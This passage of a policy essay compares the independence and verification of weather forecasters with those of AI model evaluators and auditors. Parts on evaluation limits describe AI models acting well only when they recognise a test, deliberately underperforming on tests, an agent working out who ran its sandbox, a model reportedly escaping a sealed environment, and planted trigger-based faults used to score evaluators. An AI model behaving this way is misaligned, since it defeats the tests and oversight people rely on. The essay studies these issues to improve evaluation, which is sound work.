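Within five days of the statement, NOAA received four complaints under its scientific-integrity policy. The agency hired an outside body, the National Academy of Public Administration, to investigate. Its panel found that Jacobs and Roberts had broken the policy's code of ethics intentionally, knowingly or in reckless disregard of it, both by leaving the Birmingham office out of the drafting and by issuing the statement. The panel cleared NOAA's leaders of wrongdoing over instructions that had limited forecasters' contact with the press.

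Volz (2020), in *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*, accepted all three findings. Volz ran NOAA's satellite service, so a senior official was upholding a finding against the agency's acting head. That counts in the policy's favor, but the policy also had serious limits.

The inquiry's reach was limited because the policy applied only to NOAA's own personnel, and the panel could not interview several people outside the agency who had been heavily involved. Volz acknowledged that Jacobs and Roberts had thought the statement a bad idea and had felt strong pressure from outside. The inquiry therefore blamed Jacobs and Roberts, who by their own account had argued against the rebuke, but could make no finding against the people who had insisted on it.

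The policy was also weakly enforced. Jacobs denied breaking it, and AIP reported that NOAA's acting chief scientist, Craig McLean, regretted that nobody had recommended a penalty. Despite the finding against Jacobs, the Senate confirmed Jacobs as head of NOAA in 2025.

The final decision on the September 2019 complaints came nine months later, long after the hurricane. Government Executive's *IG* (2020) reports that the inspector general, who had produced a separate report, accused the Commerce Department of obstructing its full release, which the department denied.

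Volz made ten recommendations. One was a formal agreement under which NOAA would control the scientific content of statements about severe weather and Commerce could comment on policy. Volz also recommended that scientists have a clearer right to review, comment on and amend official statements that rely on their analysis, and that Commerce adopt its own integrity policy covering political appointees. That policy would have closed only part of the gap, because the original request came from the White House, where it would not apply.

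The weather service's independence held up well in one respect. The Birmingham forecast was already public when Washington objected, so all officials could do was criticise it five days later. Weather services routinely publish forecasts several times a day, so anyone who wanted to suppress one would have to act quickly, and people would notice that it was missing. The greater danger may be to later forecasts. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General warned that the rebuke could make forecasters more hesitant in future safety messages, but did not measure whether this had happened. A forecaster who fears another rebuke might replace "no impacts" with a list of probabilities, which would be harder to criticise but less useful to someone deciding whether to leave.

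### CAISSI and the White House

AI evaluations come out irregularly, so it is much easier to stop one unnoticed than to stop a weather forecast. CAISI's recent history makes this a practical concern.

- **April 2026.** The White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre.
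- **May.** The Commerce Department took down a web page section about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why.
- **June.** The administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.
- **July.** The next director, Chris Fall, resigned. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, took over as acting director, and according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) the department expected to name a permanent one within weeks.
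- **October.** The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.
- **November.** The centre still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

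Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports the October plan, citing the news website The Information. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. The White House statement mentioned the president's new Super Intelligence Force, a report on risks that he had commissioned from science advisers, and continued American leadership.

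The official's explanation is plausible. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government imposed export controls on them, but that its results had little influence on the decision. Experts' independence is of little use if nobody consults them. Some supporters of the move also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

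Britain's AI Security Institute shows that an evaluator can be close to a government and still publish. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, yet Brundage and colleagues single the institute out for how much it discloses about its methods and findings. The American arrangement should worry people because it combines a closer reporting line, directors who leave within days or months, and an order not to publish.

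None of these accounts shows that the White House has changed a finding. The ban on publishing was also not complete, since the centre and its British counterpart released a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. But in August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick citing reports that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Security is a good reason to withhold a working method of attack, but these findings seem much less useful to an attacker.

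In its own AI plan, the administration had told the centre to research this and publish evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to whoever is in charge. In a June letter, Senator Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", which leaves nearly as much discretion (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd is a Republican, so the president's opponents are not the only people concerned about the silence.

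Lutnick had earlier told federal statisticians that their independence was "nonsense" and that only accuracy mattered (Government Executive, *Lutnick tells federal statisticians that independence is 'nonsense'*, 2025). He was speaking in August 2025, after the president had fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics following a weak jobs report. His remarks are also a concern for AI testing, although he was not discussing it, because he oversees both NOAA and CAISI. But accuracy alone is not enough, because an accurate report is little use to the public if the person it embarrasses can stop it.

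### Comparing the safeguards

Most of the available safeguards have a version for each threat, but they do not work equally well against both.

| Safeguard | Against a client | Against a government | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The client cannot withhold the fee | A levy is harder to cut than a yearly budget | Whoever runs the pool gains influence |
| Rotation or random assignment | The auditor cannot hope to please the client into renewing | Little use, since a country has one government | There are few qualified auditors |
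| Fixed terms | The client cannot end the contract early | Ministers cannot easily dismiss the director | The wish for renewal returns as the term ends |
| Duty to publish | The client cannot bury the report | Ministers cannot bury it either | Exceptions for secrecy can grow |
| Integrity rules | Staff disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods | Scientists can review statements about their work | The rules may not reach the people applying the pressure |

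Rotating auditors is a standard remedy in theory, but it is disappointing in a small market. Suppose three auditors share the six companies, and each examines a given company for three years before passing it on. Each auditor would return to that company after six years away, and in the meantime might not want a reputation for being difficult. A new auditor also needs months to learn how a company works, a serious loss in a three-year contract. Rotating the lead auditor within an audit firm would lose less knowledge, but the firm would still want to keep the client.

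A fixed term would have helped Burns only if the law had also limited the grounds for dismissal, and presidents tend to resist such limits. Any fixed term should probably be non-renewable, so that a director nearing its end isn't hoping for reappointment. Even a simple statute would be an improvement. Transformer argues that writing the centre's duties into law would help insulate it from politics. The events of 2019 suggest that the insulation would be partial, since the weather service was backed by a statute and its parent agency still issued the rebuke.

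The duty to publish looks like the most useful safeguard, because it protects against both threats and does not require a large pool of auditors. It would need a deadline, say 60 days after the tests end, and a narrow exception for details that would help an attacker. An official who used the exception would have to sign for it and state publicly that something had been withheld. An outsider with a security clearance could then check whether the withheld part was dangerous. The deadline would give AI evaluations some of the protection that weather forecasts get from being issued on a schedule, because people could see when a report was overdue.

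An evaluator who knows the full report will be published may write more cautiously, and a developer may share less information. For private auditors, a short public summary and a longer confidential report to the company's board would reduce this problem, as long as the auditor writes both.

### When a second assessor helps

Private auditors and public institutes face different threats to their independence, so having both examine each model can help, but how much depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If each wrongly clears a dangerous model 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will clear it only 4% of the time. If the public institute merely reads the auditor's report, or the developer gives both the same doctored version of the model, that figure may be close to 20%.

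In the Dorian episode, outsiders had the data they needed to disagree with the government, whose own statement linked to the hurricane centre's public maps. Private and commercial forecasters, who could read the maps as well as NOAA could, were among those who objected. They did not work for the Birmingham office or need NOAA's permission to see the data.

Something similar is possible for Kimi K3, because anyone can download the model. The British and American institutes reported in July that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. In August, as Khanna recounts, an independent researcher testing it reported that it had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached the internet. Neither government could have kept such problems quiet for long, even if it had wanted to.

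When a closed model's safety document lists no findings from one of its assessors, readers often cannot tell why. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by the American centre. The American centre may have found nothing, found nothing new, or reported its findings to the companies privately. An outsider who saw both bodies' results could quickly tell which.

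Having two assessors also protects the public only if those who pay or command them want different things. A government hostile to a developer might press its testers for a harsh report, and an auditor paid by the developer would then be a useful check. But governments probably more often want their AI companies to do well. Both the government and the developer would then welcome a mild report. Critics quoted by ABC News already fear that the centre's findings could be softened to suit the industry.

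Public and private assessors can also become dependent on each other. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the American centre license and oversee the private organisations that audit AI models. If the White House can direct the centre, it could threaten an auditor's licence, and a company that disliked a report might press it to do so. The body that licenses auditors should therefore be separate from the one that runs the government's own tests, or at least have a different chain of command.

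At a minimum, both assessors would need to test the same version of the model with the same level of access, and keep records that the other could inspect. Each would also need to be free to publish without permission from the other, the developer or a minister. Sharing this much raises the risk of a leak, so the full records might have to stay in a secure room. These drawbacks are acceptable when assessing the gravest risks, but one honest assessor is probably enough for a routine update to a chatbot.

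## Whether anyone can tell a good assessment from a bad one

An assessor whom nobody pays or threatens can still be bad at the work. In weather forecasting, comparing each day's forecast with what happened soon exposes this. Meteorologists call the comparison "verification", and CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide, describes separate methods for probabilities, maps and rare events. Customers of AI evaluators have no such daily record and must look for other evidence.

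### How to score a forecaster

One dry day does not show that a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was wrong, but a long record of such forecasts can. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *x*, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *x*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every day scores 1.

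Suppose it rains on seven days out of ten. A forecaster who says 70% every day is off by 0.3 on the wet days and 0.7 on the dry ones, and their score, the average squared error, is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. A forecaster who always says 90% scores (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25. Someone who knows nothing about the weather and says 50% every day also scores 0.25, so the second forecaster does no better than an uninformed guess.

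The skill score puts this comparison into one number. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the Brier score of a simple reference forecast. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number.

| Forecast | Brier score | Skill over a fixed 50% | Skill over a fixed 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
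| 90% every day | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% every day | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 80% on the wet days, 40% on the dry ones | 0.076 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

A forecaster's measured skill depends greatly on the reference used. Researchers usually compare a forecaster with the local frequency of rain, which is 70% here. By that standard the third forecaster has no skill either, because he has only learned the climate. The last forecaster's probabilities are too cautious, but he can tell a wet day from a dry one, which customers will pay for.

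The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of rain is *p*, a forecaster who says *f* can expect to score *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance. The forecasters who said 90% and 50% were each 20 points away from 70%, which added 0.04 to each of their scores. A buyer can therefore tie a forecaster's pay to the score without encouraging exaggeration.

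Ten days are too few to separate skill from luck. If each day's rain were independent of the last, it would take about 84 days, or roughly three months of daily forecasts, for the gap between 0.21 and 0.25 to reach twice its standard error.

### What outsiders found about a commercial forecaster

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, tested the accuracy of a leading American broadcaster's rain forecasts. The Weather Channel did not archive its forecasts, so they copied them from its public website every day for 14 months. They then compared about 169,000 forecasts, covering 42 places, with government rain records.

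The channel predicted rain too often. When it gave a 20% chance for the same day, which it did 4,930 times, rain followed 5.5% of the time. Its average same-day forecast was 23%, but it rained 18% of the time, and the gap was larger in the warmer half of the year. Its forecasts for the next few days were reliable when they were between 40% and 90%.

The forecasts quickly became less skilful the further ahead they were made. Same-day forecasts had a skill score of 36%, measured against always forecasting the usual frequency of rain. The score was 0.4% seven days ahead and −12% eight days ahead, so at eight days a viewer would have done better to assume the usual frequency. Oddly, the channel's eight-day forecasts also gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times.

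Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with one of the channel's meteorologists, attribute the excess rain in its forecasts to the way they were edited. Forecasters changed the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probabilities themselves, and software then made the smallest change to the probabilities that would fit the new words. The software seems to have treated all chances below 30% as more or less the same dry forecast. Beyond six days, the staff rarely intervened. A broadcaster also has an obvious motive for predicting too much rain, since a viewer who carries an umbrella for nothing complains less than one who gets soaked. The scores were good evidence of a fault, but it took somebody inside the company to explain it.

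In a later, larger study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) collected almost 13 million rain forecasts over two years from the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and the firm CustomWeather. According to data published with the paper, rain followed about 18% of The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts in the central states. In the upper Midwest, it followed about 14%. These figures look much better than 5.5%, but they combine forecasts made one to nine days ahead, so they do not show how far the same-day bias had shrunk. The 60% forecasts were still poor. In the central states, it rained after only 44% of them, less often than after the 50% forecasts.

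Even good data may not show which forecaster is best. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, followed the weather service and the main media forecasters in Oklahoma City for about a year and found no clear answer.

A bad forecaster does not automatically lose customers in a market, either. The Weather Channel reached more than 87 million American households when its eight-day forecasts were less accurate than simply predicting the seasonal average. Scoring helps only if somebody keeps a record of the scores and customers look at it. But anyone with an internet connection and some patience could keep that record, without the company's permission or inside information.

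### Why AI risk is harder to score

Suppose one assessor puts the yearly chance that a model helps to cause a mass-casualty attack at 1%, and another puts it at 0.1%. After a year without an attack, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, both almost perfect. It would take about 330 such years for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by twenty to one.

Evaluators can run many tests in a year, but testing has a similar limit. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. With 300 tests the upper bound is 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all of them. A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million tests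 without a failure.

The rule also makes test results look stronger than they are, because it assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to 300. Attackers also choose their questions deliberately. If 1% of all attacks get past a model's safeguards, someone who tries 300 unrelated attacks has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

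When a model changes, an evaluator's track record has to be rebuilt, at least in part. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should cover only the version, tools, users and purposes that the evaluator examined. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and a favourable report on the first use would be little evidence about the second. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, adds that an evaluator also has to specify the instructions, software and safeguards around the model. A weather forecaster's record from last year is still useful because the atmosphere follows the same physics this year, but an evaluator's record with an old chatbot is weaker evidence about its test of a new agent.

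A warning about a model may prevent the harm it predicts. After AISI found vulnerabilities in GPT-5, OpenAI fixed them before release. If no attack follows, we can't infer from that whether the vulnerabilities were serious. Weather forecasters rarely have this problem, because a hurricane warning may save lives but doesn't affect the hurricane. Evaluators can partly avoid the problem by making separate claims about the model with and without its safeguards. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests for biological risks, asks developers for both versions.

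#### When a model knows it is being tested

A model might behave well only because it has recognised a test. *The Argument*, an unsigned web essay on the limits of AI evaluation, argues that making tests look more realistic addresses the wrong problem, because a model could misbehave safely without detecting tests. It could behave well by default and misbehave only when it was confident that a situation was real and that nobody would catch it in time. Current dates, live replies from other computer systems and the details of an actual project could all give it that confidence, and they are hard to fake.

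Evaluators cannot use the rule of three to draw conclusions about use from tests if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because such a model could pass three million tests and still fail in use. There is some basis for this concern, since an agent that the British institute was testing once worked out who ran its sandbox. But a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so evaluators need evidence of a change before they call a result worthless.

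The AI Security Institute has warned that someone might manipulate a system to do badly on particular tests, so that it looks less capable than it is.

The best answer to both problems is probably to keep assessing models after release. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue through monitoring of incidents and real use, where nobody has staged the model's surroundings. The drawback is that the first sign of trouble may then be actual harm.

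### What can be checked instead

If nobody can wait for the disaster, a customer can still ask whether an evaluator's work holds up in other ways.

#### A second evaluator

Developers accept the value of a second opinion, at least in principle. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists confirming a developer's own results among the uses of outside assessments. But the AI Security Institute wrote in its early lessons that, within an evaluation, its experts usually tried each red-teaming scenario only once because the work takes many hours.

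There seems to be little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how well evaluators agree. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each of the government institutes' joint tests also ran the models, so these tests add little. The British and American institutes published a single joint assessment of Kimi K3, so readers cannot tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion separately. OpenAI assured METR that their results did not conflict, but outsiders cannot check this.

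Evaluators are still working out what it would mean for two assessments to agree. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that the network of government institutes had completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. It said that agreeing on methods should make results easier to compare. Until evaluators do agree, two teams could get different scores for the same model because one gave it more computing power or better software.

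Suppose one team finds that a model completes 20 of 100 hacking tasks, and another finds that it completes 60 of the same tasks. The gap is too large to be luck, and averaging the results would be a mistake. If the model did not cheat in the second team's test, it can do at least 60 of the tasks, and the first team failed to bring out what it could do. The higher result in capability testing therefore usually deserves more weight. This does not carry over to weather forecasts, because whether it rains can count against a forecaster who says 60% as well as one who says 20%.

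A high rate of agreement can be misleading. If one model in fifty is dangerous, an assessor who clears every model without examining it is right 98% of the time, and two such assessors always agree. Evaluators therefore need to show how they rate the dangerous models.

#### Planted faults

A supervisor could create that model deliberately. It could take twenty copies of a freely available model and train ten to do something forbidden but harmless, such as revealing a recipe for a fictional poison when a user mentions a certain town. Evaluators would receive all twenty without being told which were faulty, and estimate the probability that each one was. The supervisor would know the answers, so it could score the evaluators as Bickel and Kim scored The Weather Channel.

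A test of evaluators would have to count false alarms as well as misses, or an evaluator could get full marks by calling every model faulty. A test with ten faulty models would also give only a rough estimate of an evaluator's detection rate. An evaluator who caught eight of them might have a true rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%.

The larger worry is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. An odd trick planted in a model may be easier to see than dangerous abilities that came from ordinary training. Good results would therefore be weaker evidence than bad ones, but a supervisor could still reasonably refuse to license an evaluator that missed most of the planted faults.

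As a simpler check on its own tests, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' results on them with their results on the tasks it has shared. It also puts distinctive strings of text in its test files so it can search for leaked copies. The AI Security Institute guards against the opposite error, making a model look too capable, by measuring the model on different tasks from those used to find the best way to prompt it.

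#### Predictions registered before release

An evaluator cannot usefully be scored on whether a model ends civilisation, but it can predict many smaller things. Before a release it could lodge statements like these with a public body:

- There is a 70% chance that outside researchers will publish a general way past the model's safeguards within three months.
- There is a 20% chance that another evaluator will get the model to complete more than half of a named set of hacking tasks.
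- There is a 10% chance that a study with human volunteers will find that the model helps novices more than internet search does.

The last kind of prediction would be especially valuable, because the AI Security Institute has called it an open question how far cheap, quick tests can replace slow ones. An evaluator who often correctly predicted the results of slow tests from those of quick ones would have shown a skill that customers need.

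These records would grow slowly. An evaluator who made ten predictions for each of four releases a year would need about two years to reach the 84 predictions from the rain example, and those would be weaker evidence than 84 independent predictions because many would be about the same model. Evaluators might also pick easy questions, so someone else should choose them. Evaluators who predict jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards) well may not predict catastrophes well, though a good record on jailbreaks is better evidence than a confident tone.

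A related safeguard is to decide beforehand what a result will mean. The AI Security Institute aims to define in advance which results would put a model above a dangerous threshold. This stops an evaluator or a minister from explaining away a high score afterwards.

### A standard for the evaluator's working conditions

Customers can also check whether an evaluator was in a position to do good work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testing groups, published a standard for this in December 2025, according to *Governance*, a web page of Transluce, the non-profit that chairs the forum. The standard, AEF-1, is titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* and comes with a checklist.

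In Adan and colleagues' summary of the requirements, the evaluator needs at least the freedom to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally access to its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and must control the scope of the work, the methods and how it presents the results.

SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains how it applies the conditions. It publishes which versions of a model it had and for how long, says so if its access was too limited, and discloses any funding. Developers may see a report before publication and point out confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio leaves something out, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions. This last rule is good because readers otherwise can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph matters.

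The checklist's section on conflicts of interest has drawn the sharpest criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the question covers only staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which METR answered "no" on simultaneous employment although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman appears to have learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which suggests that METR told readers more than the checklist required.

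The standard also forbids a developer from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it the year before. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Most of these gaps look easy to close by adding a few questions to the checklist. Bak-Coleman also raises a problem that is harder to fix, because no form can reveal whether an evaluator is hoping to get access to the next model.

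The forum thinks more is needed, and AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for several evaluators inside each leading company who are free to say where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff. Published disagreements would give outsiders some of the evidence they now lack about evaluators.

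Customers cannot tell from AEF-1 whether the work was good, nor can they tell from the Assurance Levels, which describe how deeply an auditor looked. An inspector might confirm that a forecaster has working thermometers, plenty of time and no financial interest in what the forecasts say, and still not know whether the forecasts are accurate. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed an EU body that would go further and audit the methods and results of evaluations, including those of the Commission's own AI Office. Such a body would be much more effective if it could rerun tests and plant faults than if it only read reports.

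### Who has to prove what

Some critics think better evaluators would not solve the main problem. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that such regimes put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because companies may carry on until somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous. The essay, by an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, argues that companies should have to prove beyond doubt that their research will not cause human extinction, since leading experts have warned that AI could. It adds that evaluators admit they cannot call any system safe.

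The same test results can lead to a model being released or held back, depending on who has to prove what. Suppose a model passes 300 tests without a failure. If the public must prove danger, the model goes on sale, because nobody has found any. If the developer must prove that failures are rarer than one in a million, the model stays in the laboratory. By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about one in 100, with 95% confidence.

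The essay is less convincing when it says that evaluations make sense only with regulations that do not exist, because some now do. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an Illinois law of July 2026 will require large developers to have annual independent audits of their catastrophic-risk assessments from 2028. But having to hire an auditor does not oblige a developer to stop if the auditor finds a problem. The essay's author knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a company to delay or restrict a model. The American export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 later showed that a government can stop a model, although the testing centre's results apparently had little to do with those controls.

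Most of the direct replies came from readers of the essay, several of whom argued that legislators find it easier to require existing tests than to invent new ones. One compared AI with American medicines, which companies once sold with few restrictions. The requirement to prove that a drug was safe and effective came only after public outcry over a disaster, and it built on weaker laws. On this view, the evaluators are building tests that a stricter law will need.

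Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closest to a reply from an evaluator. It proposes that developers make explicit claims about safety, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. This moves the first part of the burden to the developer, who has to say what is safe and why. The proposal would fully answer the objection only if an unverified claim stopped a release, and Apollo has no power to make that happen. Apollo accepts that evaluations inside companies may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

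The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. That danger seems real when a company can advertise a clean report to readers who do not know how little 300 clean tests prove.

The objection is a strong argument against treating a clean report as permission, but not a good argument against testing. A developer who had to prove safety would also need tests, and someone competent to check them. If no one could provide the required proof, the rule would amount to a ban. The essay's author would welcome that, but the rule should then be defended as a ban, not as a higher standard of evidence.

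The Birmingham weather office normally issues a tropical-storm warning at a 50–60% chance. A government could likewise set the level of estimated risk at which a developer must delay a model, instead of requiring proof of danger or proof of safety. It could also treat wide uncertainty in the estimate as a reason not to release the model. For a harm as grave as a biological attack, the risk level that triggers a delay would have to be far below 50%, and evaluators' estimates would be hardest to check at such low probabilities.

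## Whether to fix the division of labour or a procedure for deciding it

A government that has chosen who should test AI systems must also decide how firmly to commit to that choice. It can set out who does what and keep to that for years, or it can agree only on a procedure for assigning tasks and reassign them when the technology changes. The United States has tried both in weather forecasting. The 1991 policy, which included a promise not to compete, divided the roles, though badly. The policy that replaced it in 2004 mostly set out a procedure.

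### The case for fixed roles

In 2004 John Toohey-Morales led the National Council of Industrial Meteorologists, an association of private forecasters. He told Route Fifty (*New NOAA information policy stirs debate*, 2004) that firms had invested millions in new ways of giving the public weather information, and asked what incentive they had to continue if the government competed with them. He objected less to any particular government technology than to the lack of clear limits on what the agency could develop.

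The same worry could stop a company from investing in AI tests. Suppose a firm can build a test suite for $2 million and expects it to bring in $1 million a year for four years. If there is a 30% chance each year that a public institute will give away an equivalent and end the firm's sales, expected revenue falls from $4 million to about $1.8 million. That is less than the suite costs to build, so the firm should not build it. This risk can deter the firm even if the institute never releases a rival product.

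Either fixed roles or a long notice period would solve this problem. If the institute had to announce its plans two years ahead, the firm would be sure of recovering its $2 million, and its expected revenue would rise to about $3.2 million. The need to encourage investment is therefore a reason to make the institute's plans predictable, which a procedure can also do.

The argument from responsibility is harder to answer this way. People need to know beforehand whose job it is to warn them, because there is no time to consult while a tornado approaches. When the government was cutting the weather agency's staff in 2025, Peter Neilley of The Weather Company, a commercial forecaster, told Axios that it was "not an option" to stop issuing tornado warnings (*Possible NOAA layoffs alarm broader weather forecasting community*, 2025). He seems to have taken for granted whose job it was to issue them.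 A hospital has no such certainty about who should warn it of a dangerous AI model.

Changing roles also causes resentment, even when there are good reasons for the change. The National Research Council noted that people feel entitled to what they have enjoyed in the past, and that some firms regarded the 1991 promise as a contract, whatever its legal status.

### Why "Fair Weather" preferred a procedure

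*Fair Weather* nevertheless rejected detailed boundaries in 2003. It argued that even if government, business and universities could agree on a precise division of labour, changes in technology and customers' needs would soon make the agreement obsolete. Better forecasts of El Niño, for example, would create new business in farming, energy and insurance. Easier access to government data would destroy some businesses and make others possible, such as personal forecasts sent to mobile phones. According to the National Academies, the need for better ways of handling conflict and change was one of the report's strongest conclusions.

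The committee considered six options for the 1991 policy, including keeping it, deleting the non-competition clause and scrapping the whole document. It thought that deleting the clause without putting anything in its place would leave some companies feeling cheated, and that they would go on lobbying Congress. Its first three recommendations were meant to provide the replacement:

1. The weather service should adopt a policy that sets out how it makes decisions about products, technologies and services, instead of rigidly defining roles.
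2. It should set up an independent advisory committee of data users and people from government, business and universities. Outsiders could already write letters and attend meetings, but they had no say while an idea was taking shape, and firms had no recourse if a letter achieved nothing.
3. A neutral host, such as the American Meteorological Society, should hold regular meetings about the partnership. The weather service controlled its own users' meetings, whereas the society's members came in equal numbers from the three sectors.

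A procedure also needs some standard for the decisions. *Fair Weather* took one from an earlier National Research Council study and printed it as Box 4.3. Under these criteria, the government should consider leaving a product to private firms when:

- no overriding concern, such as health or safety, requires government control
- research, education and the government's own work would not suffer greatly if access became restricted
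- private organisations want to take over the work
- the underlying science is mature, so there is no serious doubt about how to interpret the data
- vigorous competition exists or is at least plausible, which matters most when the government would be the main customer
- an interruption would not do existing users much harm

Box 4.3 lists further conditions for handing over data collection, including a stable long-term supply and an established way to check quality. The National Research Council wanted officials to apply the criteria case by case and to reconsider their decisions as circumstances changed.

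This is a much better test than asking whether a company could do the work. The farm forecasts that ended in 1996 would probably have failed it, because many small growers had no affordable replacement. But the criteria have no weights, so the outcome would still depend heavily on who was deciding. An official who wanted to keep those forecasts could cite the growers, and one who wanted to end them could cite the hundreds of private weather companies.

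### How the American policy has worked

NOAA adopted its 2004 *Policy on Partnerships in the Provision of Environmental Information*, which covers the whole agency, after receiving 1,473 comments on a draft. In it, NOAA promises to consult people before it starts, changes or ends a significant service, to treat similar organisations alike, and to tell anyone who wants a special service that others may be able to provide it. Ed Johnson, the weather service's planning director, told Government Executive that the policy was a commitment to openness that would not instantly change any service (*NOAA pledges to better disseminate weather information*, 2004).

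Some companies wanted more protection. In August 2005 NOAA proposed adding that it would avoid duplication and competition "in areas not related to the NOAA mission". Of the 139 people and groups who commented, 119 opposed restricting or privatising the agency's services. One commenter asked how any information that NOAA collected could be unrelated to its mission. NOAA kept the phrase in the final version of January 2006, but it offers firms little protection if the agency itself decides what its mission includes.

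The weather service's current rules are more concrete. The National Weather Service's *Managing the Provision of Environmental Information* (2023) normally requires at least 30 days for comments before a substantial change to a significant service. Turning a text product into graphics would count as substantial, but reformatting its paragraphs as bullet points would not. Staff may have to consult the public even when a budget cut forces the change, so that users can suggest ways to limit the harm. That rule would have helped the orchard owners of 1996. But 30 days is far too short to protect an investment, since the firm in the example above needed two years.

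The advisory committee took much longer to establish than the policy. In 2012 NOAA's Science Advisory Board confirmed a standing working group on environmental information services, partly to act as a sounding board for the partnership policy (NOAA Science Advisory Board, *Environmental Information Services Working Group Orientation*). Congress wrote the group into law in 2017. It still existed in August 2026, when NOAA was seeking new members (Wengren, 2026, *Call for NOAA Science Advisory Board and Working Group Members*).

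The NOAA Science Advisory Board's *2025 Environmental Information Services Working Group Report to the United States Congress* (2025) described a consensus about public and private roles that had "matured and flourished" over two decades. This is encouraging, because the working group's members come from outside NOAA and include people from private companies. But the group also asked NOAA to bring in bodies such as the National Academies to help clarify those roles, which suggests that not everyone agreed on them. Its members were also trying to defend NOAA against severe cuts at the time, so they had reason to stress agreement.

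Any peace between NOAA and private weather companies may also be due more to the industry's growth than to the procedure. The group valued the private part of the industry at $15 billion a year, and a company with rising sales has less reason to fight over a free forecast. The 2025 cuts also showed that the policy binds NOAA's offices but does not prevent a president from shrinking the agency.

#### The missing arbiter

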